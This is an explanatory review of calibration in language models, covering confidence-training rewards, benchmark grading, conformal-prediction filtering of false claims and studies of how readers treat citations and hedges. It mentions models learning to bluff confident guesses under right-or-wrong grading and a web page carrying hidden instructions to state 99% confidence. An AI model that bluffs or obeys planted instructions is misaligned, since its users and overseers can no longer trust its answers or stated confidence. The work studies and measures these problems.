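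Calibration errors are much larger on harder questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, reports root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. By late November 2026, the most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with an error of 39 points. The next two each answered about 46% correctly, but one had an error of 20 points and the other 51. Scale's February figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, include Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 50 points, GPT-5 Pro at 49 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 46. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of about seven points on ConfidenceBench, which uses a slightly different measure.

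Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have an error of 82 points at 8% accuracy but only 35 points at 55% accuracy. The model with an error of 20 points must have stated lower confidence, averaging at most about 67%, because its average confidence can't have exceeded its accuracy by more than 20 points.

The exam probably also exaggerates models' overconfidence. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, including some that the models had answered confidently. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on such a set, although the effect should be weaker for later models. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation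 FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale, now also publishes a version that it updates in response to outside feedback.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used open problems, which have no answer key. In August 2026 they prompted GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), each with a machine-checked proof, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that the proof software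 doesn't yet cover.

| Stated probability of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score from stating 50% for every problem. But higher estimates did go with more successes, and AUROC was 0.714. Four of the 17 problems rated 75% or above were successes, compared with five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the estimates are useful for ranking but badly wrong as probabilities.

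The evidence on ranking is weaker than the evidence on overconfidence, because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of linked problems solved with the same arguments. The design also favours overconfidence, because the model kept only the problems it was optimistic about, which will include many it misjudged. Still, selection alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 62%. The model had also been told to think in terms of one or two focused sessions, but it worked on the list for almost three weeks.

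### Why a squared-error reward elicits honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score. If the model states confidence *q*, the reward is

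*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², which equals 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong answer earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model gets its highest average score for a given answer, *p*², by stating the true probability. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average if the model states 80%. An answer with a 30% chance scores at most 0.09 on average, and −0.39 if the model states 99%.

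The reward needs the 1 for a right answer because without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *z* instead of its square, the expected reward would be a straight line in *q*, so the model would do best to state 100% whenever *p* is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. Statisticians call a score that makes honesty optimal a proper scoring rule.

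The derivation shows what a perfect optimiser would do. Training may stop well short of that, and during training an answer counts as right if the answer key or checker accepts it.

### Results of confidence training

Finlay and colleagues compared several rewards by training models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on the same 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. In their own method, CALIBER, the model estimates its confidence before and after reasoning. The first estimate can be based only on the question, so the reward compares it with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The second is about a particular answer, so the reward compares it with whether that answer is right. The table gives results on 1,000 similar problems, using the second estimate for CALIBER.

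| Training reward | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (format training only) | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Right or wrong only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

When training rewarded only right answers, the model's stated confidence gave almost no information about which answers were right. RLCR fixed most of this problem with little loss of accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy was 78.9% with the right-or-wrong reward, 78.6% with RLCR and 78.0% with CALIBER. CALIBER's calibration advantage over RLCR is large for the smaller model and slight for the larger one, for which RLCR had the better AUROC and Brier score. Finlay and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same 1,000 problems, so all the calibration figures look somewhat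 better than they would on new problems.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with the rearranged form of RLCR's reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong, but its stated confidence now showed readers which answers were doubtful.

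They also trained a model to mark doubtful steps as it reasoned, so that software could fetch a document before the model answered. With a probe deciding which markers to act on, the system triggered retrieval for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. About 83% of the answers that triggered retrieval were wrong, which is less impressive than it sounds because the model got most of the questions wrong overall.

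Wang and colleagues found that such training can stall because a model learns only from the confidence values it states. They proved that training reinforces a value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a value that appears once in 1,000 responses gets almost no reinforcement, even when it would be the right one. After RLCR training, the small model Qwen3-8B still used a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

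Their remedy, CalibSFT, has the model practise stating a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times. Each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds 20 times, its success rate is 0.4, so the target is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. Across the 50 attempts, these targets average 0.4, which matches the success rate. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

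Across eight mathematics test sets, the extra stage lowered RLCR's average ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points and raised its average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. It also improved both measures for four other training methods. Wang and colleagues' claim that RLCR failed to improve discrimination during training looks too strong, because on the same eight sets average AUROC rose from 0.72 in the untrained model to 0.82 with RLCR alone.

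Training a model to state its confidence may not require reinforcement learning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used ordinary training examples to teach Qwen3-14B to state the number that a probe had read from its activations. ECE on familiar kinds of questions fell from 0.178 to 0.024. This gives users who can't see inside the model access to the probe's information, including any errors.

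### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues found that popular benchmarks rarely give credit for "I don't know", and they argue that this encourages models to bluff. Guessing a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a mark on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Students guess for the same reason in exams without negative marking.

The remedy that Kalai's team proposes is to announce a confidence threshold *t* with the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected mark for answering is

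*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 marks. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average and is worth giving, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks that developers compete on. A separate test for hallucination would do little, they argue, while every other test still pays for guesses.

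The results from Finlay's team fit part of this account, since right-or-wrong rewards pushed AUROC almost to chance at both model sizes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, for the finding that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. But neither result isolates the effect of public benchmarks. A developer could train for calibrated confidence and still report right-or-wrong scores.

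A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can estimate its own chances. By GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates, attempting all 87 conjectures would have been worthwhile at a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses one mark. It would have scored 9 − 78 = −69, while declining every problem would have scored zero. Negative marks would give developers a reason to improve the model's estimates, but they don't provide a method for doing so.

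Errors in the answer key cause problems in practice, especially at high thresholds. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right, but the key is wrong for one question in ten. The model's answer will match the key only about 86% of the time. At a threshold of 90%, where an answer marked wrong loses nine marks, the model would score better by declining a question it can answer reliably.

Choosing a threshold is also awkward because the right one depends on the use. A quiz player may want any answer with at least a 30% chance of being right, while the council would want far more certainty about its footbridge. "I don't know" also hides the difference between an answer with a 10% chance and one with a 70% chance. Stated probabilities show that difference and let each reader apply a different cutoff.

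The two approaches are closely related. Multiplying Kalai's marks by 1 − *t* changes no decision, and it makes a right answer worth 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*. Suppose the examiner draws *t* uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is above *t*. Its average mark is then *q* − *q*²/2 if the answer is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these marks gives exactly RLCR's reward. Rewarding calibrated confidence is therefore equivalent to averaging the penalty rule's marks over every threshold, and it seems the better choice wherever an answer can include a confidence number. The penalty rule remains useful for products that have to either answer or decline.

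Neither scheme transfers easily to long answers. A research report with 300 claims can't simply be scored as one answer or one refusal, and a developer who penalised each false claim would also have to decide how much credit to give a true but trivial one.

### New questions and single answers

Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. After training on mathematics, Finlay's smaller CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.028 on similar problems but 0.296 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it answered only 5% correctly. For RLCR, the ECE rose from 0.092 to 0.546. After learning to state its probe's number, Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The latter was still far better than the 0.542 it had before training, so the improvement partly carried over.

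Averages can also hide differences in accuracy within one set of questions. Suppose half of a model's 80% statements concern famous bridges and are right 95% of the time, while the other half concern small local ones and are right 65% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated at 80% overall, but the council should trust its statements about small bridges less than that. The council would need many results for small bridges to discover this. Even with 100 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy by about four points either way. Conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, can use confidence scores to produce sets of answers that contain the correct one in a guaranteed share of cases, but it also needs new questions to resemble the old ones.

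A calibrated number also doesn't show whether any single answer is right. If four in five of a model's 80% statements are right, the reader still can't tell which ones are wrong. The reader can use the number to decide which claim to check first, or whether a decision can tolerate the risk. But it can't replace the inspection report as evidence for the deck's capacity, and readers may take "80%" to mean something other than what the model's record supports.

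A model's stated confidence is also an output, so anything that can distort an answer can distort the confidence too. A web page could contain hidden instructions to state 99%. Training can distort confidence more subtly. A model rewarded by a checker learns to estimate how likely the checker is to accept its answer. If the model and the checker both rely on the outdated table, the model could state 95% confidence in the wrong capacity and still get a nearly perfect calibration score.

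## Conformal prediction: statistical guarantees and their assumptions

Conformal prediction uses a model's record on past cases with known answers to set a threshold that guarantees correct results for a stated share of new cases. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones.

### From ranges to factual claims

Statisticians developed conformal prediction for problems such as predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version called split conformal prediction. A developer fits a model to data from some patients and measures its errors on the rest. If roughly nine in ten of those errors are below 4 mmHg, the doctor reports each new prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg, and about 90% of these ranges will contain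 the true result. A less accurate model produces wider ranges, but they contain the true result just as often.

For a multiple-choice question, conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a range. Free text is harder because nobody can list every possible sentence. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) solves this by making answers less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is more likely to be correct than a sentence that also names the farm, just as a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the true value. The easiest way to make a longer answer less specific is to delete claims.

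### The algorithm for factual claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's algorithm works in six steps:

1. The model answers *n* calibration questions, and software splits each answer into claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true. Any confidence estimate will do.
3. People label each claim true or false.
4. For each question, a program finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true.
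5. The program sorts these *n* thresholds from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
6. For each new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and a model joins the rest into a text.

Suppose a calibration answer contains four claims that score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the third is false. The threshold for that answer is just above 0.70, which removes the false claim but also the true claim that scored 0.60. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold, because no claim needs to be removed.

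With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the program picks the 90th smallest threshold. If that threshold is 0.82, the program deletes every claim that scores below it when the council's model answers a new question about the footbridge. At least 90% of new answers filtered this way will contain only true claims. This is stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims are true, because a single false claim makes the whole answer a failure.

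The error rate also sets a minimum number of calibration questions. A 10% rate requires at least nine. With eight, the formula gives the ninth smallest threshold, which doesn't exist, so the only way to keep the guarantee is to delete everything.

### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

Imagine that somebody also labels the claims in the new answer and finds its own lowest safe threshold. There are now 100 thresholds, 99 from the calibration questions and one from the new question. The questions are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. In that case, the new question's threshold is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. If there are no ties,

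P(new threshold ≤ 90th smallest calibration threshold) = 90/100

When this inequality holds, the program's threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer. In general, the chance of success is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so the method is at most slightly more conservative than necessary.

The proof relies on exchangeability, but not on how the model works or how good the scores are. Questions drawn independently from the same population meet this assumption, but an adversary who picks questions after studying the system breaks it. Developers can also break it while preparing the data. Vellore and Jha (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* against removing calibration cases that the model got wrong, because the remaining cases would be easier than the new ones.

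In the guarantee, "true" means true by the standard used to label the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and counted subjective claims as acceptable. The guarantee covers the final text only if the model that joins the remaining claims adds nothing to them.

Even under these conditions, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If the 99 questions happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low. With 99 questions, the true success rate for a particular set is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) showed that split conformal prediction limits this variation without modification. With a very small calibration set, the success rate can still be far from 90%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves for calibration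 and testing, the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine points, though the small size of the test half caused part of that.

### Deleted claims and empty answers

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by sampling five more answers and counting how many repeated it. Only about 25% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims before filtering. The filter raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions from Google users, the share of answers free of false claims rose by about 15 percentage points, with a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount, with a tenth removed.

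Some of the filtered answers contained very little information. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his politics and his work as a historian. After filtering, it gave his years of birth and death and called him a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

Better scores keep more of an answer. Random scores could also meet the 90% target, but only with a threshold high enough to delete nearly everything, because a false claim would often have the highest score in its answer. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured the effect on medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. At a 10% error rate, the score based on repeated sampling kept an average of 24% of the claims, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%. A more accurate model would probably keep more, because it would make fewer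 false claims.

For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", meeting the 90% target required deleting almost the whole answer. Cherian and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each question, at a level that should preserve at least 70% of the claims. This left the shingles answer nearly intact, with a stated 63% probability of containing no false claims. Across the medical questions, these stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, so more than a third of answers labelled 63% would be expected to contain at least one false claim.

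GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the labels in that experiment by judging whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had also written some of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore applied to agreement with those answers. It would apply to medical truth only if both the reference answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were correct.

An empty answer always passes the test. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof depends on this rule, because otherwise some questions would have no safe threshold. But the rule can make the overall success rate much higher than the rate among answers with any content. Suppose 90 of 100 filtered answers pass, and 40 of them are empty. Of the 60 answers with content, only 50 are fully correct, or 83%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and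 the success rate among those alone. Anyone offering a conformal guarantee should publish both numbers.

### Averages and individual questions

The guarantee, like good calibration, can hold overall but fail badly for one medical topic or one kind of patient. In an extreme example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's 95% ranges never contain the true value for patients under 25 and contain it slightly more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

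Statisticians call the overall guarantee marginal coverage. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance of being right for a person with their exact age, symptoms and history. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that no useful method can guarantee this for continuous data without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a later version of the result, in which any method that guaranteed conditional coverage for every possible distribution would have to give ranges of infinite average width at almost every input that doesn't recur.

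The reason is that past cases can't establish anything for certain about an input that has never occurred before. For example, patients aged exactly 43.7 with a particular blood count might respond to the drug completely differently. Data that include no such patient can't rule this out, so a method that has to be right in every conceivable world must allow for it. It can do so only by giving a range that excludes nothing or, in the case of a claim filter, an empty answer.

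*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, notes two exceptions. A method can do better if the true distribution is known or assumed, or if the exact input has a positive probability of recurring. The second could help with a question that thousands of people ask in the same words, but most questions to a language model are not repeated that way.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The method is then wrong for 0.5% of all patients, and even if all of them belong to one group containing 10% of patients, the error rate in that group is only 5%. But 99.5% ranges are usually far too wide to be useful. They prove that no method can do much better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common. With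 99 calibration questions, the claim filter could reach 99.5% only by deleting everything.

Guarantees for specific groups become practical when the developer names the groups in advance. The simplest approach is to calibrate each medical topic separately, so that the threshold for cardiology questions is based only on cardiology questions. Cherian and colleagues use a more flexible version for groups that may overlap. They fit a formula that predicts the necessary threshold from features of the question, which guarantees the target rate within every listed group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also lists methods that guarantee coverage separately for each correct label. These methods suit classification better than open questions.

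To test the grouped method, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped them by how often readers had viewed those pages. A biography passed if it contained no more than three false claims. The scores were so weak that a stricter standard would have left little text. With a single threshold, the share of biographies that passed varied with the popularity of the page. The grouped method kept that share close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

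This is an improvement, but it needs a lot of labelled data. The smallest group contained 1.5% of the people, so a calibration set of 5,890 biographies included only about 90 from that group. The guarantee is still an average within each group.

### Calibration data from another model

Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when new cases don't match the calibration data. Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering in retrieval systems, using biographies, mathematics problems and questions from Google users. They gave each model a reference text with enough information to answer correctly, so bad search results couldn't explain any failures.

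For one comparison, they calibrated the filter twice for each of three small open models, once with 50 questions answered by the model under test and once with 50 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, which GPT-4 had answered. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers containing only true claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target for Qwen3-4B, but they did so by deleting many more true claims, and they behaved differently with the other two models.

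The model wasn't the only difference in this comparison. GPT-4 had answered without reference texts, and people had labelled its claims, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled those in the new study. With only 50 calibration questions, chance alone would also typically move the success rate by about four points. But a developer who reuses somebody else's labelled data would face all of these differences, so the test is still a reason for caution about that practice.

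Chen's team also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by GPT-5 nano. They kept only the false claims that the model labelled as ones it might have produced. As the share of false claims rose, the success rate dropped sharply below the target. This was a harsh test because the selection favoured errors that the model was likely to accept as true. Similar errors could appear in practice if a search engine began returning misleading pages.

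### Changed settings after calibration

A guarantee can also fail when the questions and the trained model stay the same but the settings used to run the model change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed two settings that companies often adjust after release. The first, quantization, stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The second, temperature, controls how strongly the model favours its most probable options.

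They tested eight small open models on four datasets of multiple-choice or classification questions. They calibrated the method in each of 12 configurations, which combined three levels of quantization with four temperatures, aiming for sets of options that contained the correct answer 90% of the time. They then ran the models with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer, averaged over the eight models.

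| Question set | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings: average | Calibrated with other settings: worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth set, MobileActions, the average effects were within a few points of the target.

Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 30% at a temperature of 2. With the same weights, the model gives it about 3% at a temperature of 0.5. If calibration at the higher temperature produced a rule to keep every option above 20%, the set would include the correct answer at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5.

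The size of the effect was hard to predict. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept 4-bit quantization and averaged over the temperatures in use, coverage on DBpedia-14 under the worst calibration settings ranged from 22% to 89%, depending on the model. In some other cases, the mismatch made the sets too cautious. The largest model had only about seven billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved open-ended answers, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to claim filtering in frontier systems. But claim scores based on token probabilities or repeated sampling also depend on temperature, so claim filters have no obvious protection from the same problem.

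### What corrections for shift must assume

If the mix of questions changes, a developer can weight the calibration questions to match the new mix. For example, if questions about small bridges make up 10% of the calibration questions but half of the new ones, each should count five times, and each of the other calibration questions about 0.56 times. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that this restores the guarantee only if the correct answers depend on the questions in the same way as before and the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of question has become.

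The first condition fails if the facts change, for example when a new safety standard lowers the permitted load on every footbridge. The second is very hard to meet for text, because prompts vary in so many ways that nobody can estimate the ratios reliably. If the calibration data contain very few questions like the new one, the new question's weight can also be so large relative to the others that the method returns every possible answer, which is valid but useless.

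Lin and colleagues' method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. The classifier's output supplies the weights, and a cap stops any single new question from dominating. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the method gave more reliable coverage than the standard one when the subject changed. It needs a batch of the new questions but not their correct answers. It also relies on the numbers capturing whatever makes the new questions harder.

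An older approach from 2023 allows any kind of shift between the old and new data and lets the developer choose the weights by judgment. Its coverage can fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the two sets of data differ. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this gap without the correct answers to the new questions.

Weighting by prompt doesn't help when the model's settings change, because the prompts may be the same. For that case, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated each configuration separately and used the most conservative threshold. This brought coverage back to 90% in nearly every case but produced larger sets of options. Pooling the data from all 12 configurations instead gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Using the most conservative threshold requires calibration data for every configuration that might be used, and the questions must still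 be exchangeable within each one.

Chen's team tried something similar for false claims by adding them to the calibration data. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were false replacements, calibrating with 10% false replacements left the success rate far below the target. Calibrating with a large enough share brought the rate back to the target, but many more answers were empty. A developer would also have to guess the share of false claims in advance.

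The most dependable remedy is to label a new set of answers after each change. A claim filter with 99 calibration questions and 20 claims per answer would require checking nearly 2,000 claims each time. The operator also has to know that something has changed, which is difficult when the company supplying the model updates it without notice.

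## How people respond to citations and stated confidence

An accurate citation or a well-calibrated confidence estimate improves a decision only if somebody uses it. Readers can ignore the citation, misread the estimate, or treat either one as a reason not to check the answer.

### How often readers open the sources

Browsing records are better evidence than surveys of how much people check, because people may overstate this in surveys. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

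The true figure could be somewhat higher. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April by repeating the searches, so some links may have differed from those people saw. But according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a shorter account of the same data, a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted towards the summary, which could have raised the figure. The undercount would have to be very large for clicking to be common. Clicks may be rare partly because many searches don't need checking.

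Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after they adjusted for the length and form of the query, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it.

People seem to check references more often when told to judge accuracy, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The sample is too small to rank the chatbots.

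People can also question an answer without opening a link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. However, a user who replies "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim. The conversations came from people who had agreed to share them, and the records don't show whether anyone opened a link.

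About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, so users may often have had no link to open. The 1.3% figure probably understates how often users could see sources, because some chatbots display them in ways that the records didn't preserve.

### What links do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 US adults in the spring of 2024. Each participant read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same wording.

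Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups. The baseline group saw the answers without links and knew that AI had written them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of these ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how the other groups differed from the baseline.

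| What participants saw | People | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presented as an ordinary search result | 842 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of well or poorly supported statements | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | 857 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | 812 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

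Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The main analysis overstated the certainty of this result because it treated each person's nine ratings as independent. In a more cautious test, Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, and about 3% of the reshuffles produced an effect as large as the one for links. The figure was 27% for the difference in trust between AI answers and ordinary search results, so the evidence that people trust AI search less comes mainly from their willingness to share.

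Li and Aral also tested whether participants noticed bad links. They made a second version of seven answers, replacing one link with a broken link in five of them and with an irrelevant link in the other two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that chance could explain. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are hallucinated or broken, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people don't notice one bad link in an answer. Participants might have trusted an answer less if all its sources had been invented.

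Google's answer to the inflation question recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still significantly raised trust in the answer, although the article's title could have alerted a reader to the mistake.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask their own questions. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and each participant saw no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search had found for the answer, while others got pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions. On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

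After adjustment for demographic differences, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, so participants evidently paid some attention to relevance. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but with samples of this size, a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance.

Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%), by moving the mouse over the citation number to display the web address. Most participants did this rarely or never, but 42% did it at least once. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.6, about the same as for answers with no citations. So the extra trust seems to disappear when people check the citations, although the number of checked answers was small.

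Checking was also associated with lower trust in general. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. More worryingly, participants who looked at a random citation showed no detectable loss of trust in the chatbot's later answers.

### Hedges and highlighted doubts

Models can express confidence in words as well as numbers, but readers interpret the same words differently. Suppose a model writes "fairly sure" when its answers are right 80% of the time. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 60% will check more than necessary, and one who takes it to mean 95% will check too little. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied this problem using reports on climate change, which defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability. Printing the numerical range beside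 it brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

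A year earlier, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, but they measured how readers respond, which has probably changed less than the models have.

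A hedge might also prompt people to open the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, found that participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

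The study had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted almost every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, even though they couldn't have known whether the source matched. It is plausible that hedges encourage checking, but this needs a proper test.

Li and Aral used highlighting to show doubts about individual statements. They describe it as revealing the AI's confidence, but they assigned the colours by hand, marking statements with valid references in green and claims that conflicted with other evidence online in orange. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

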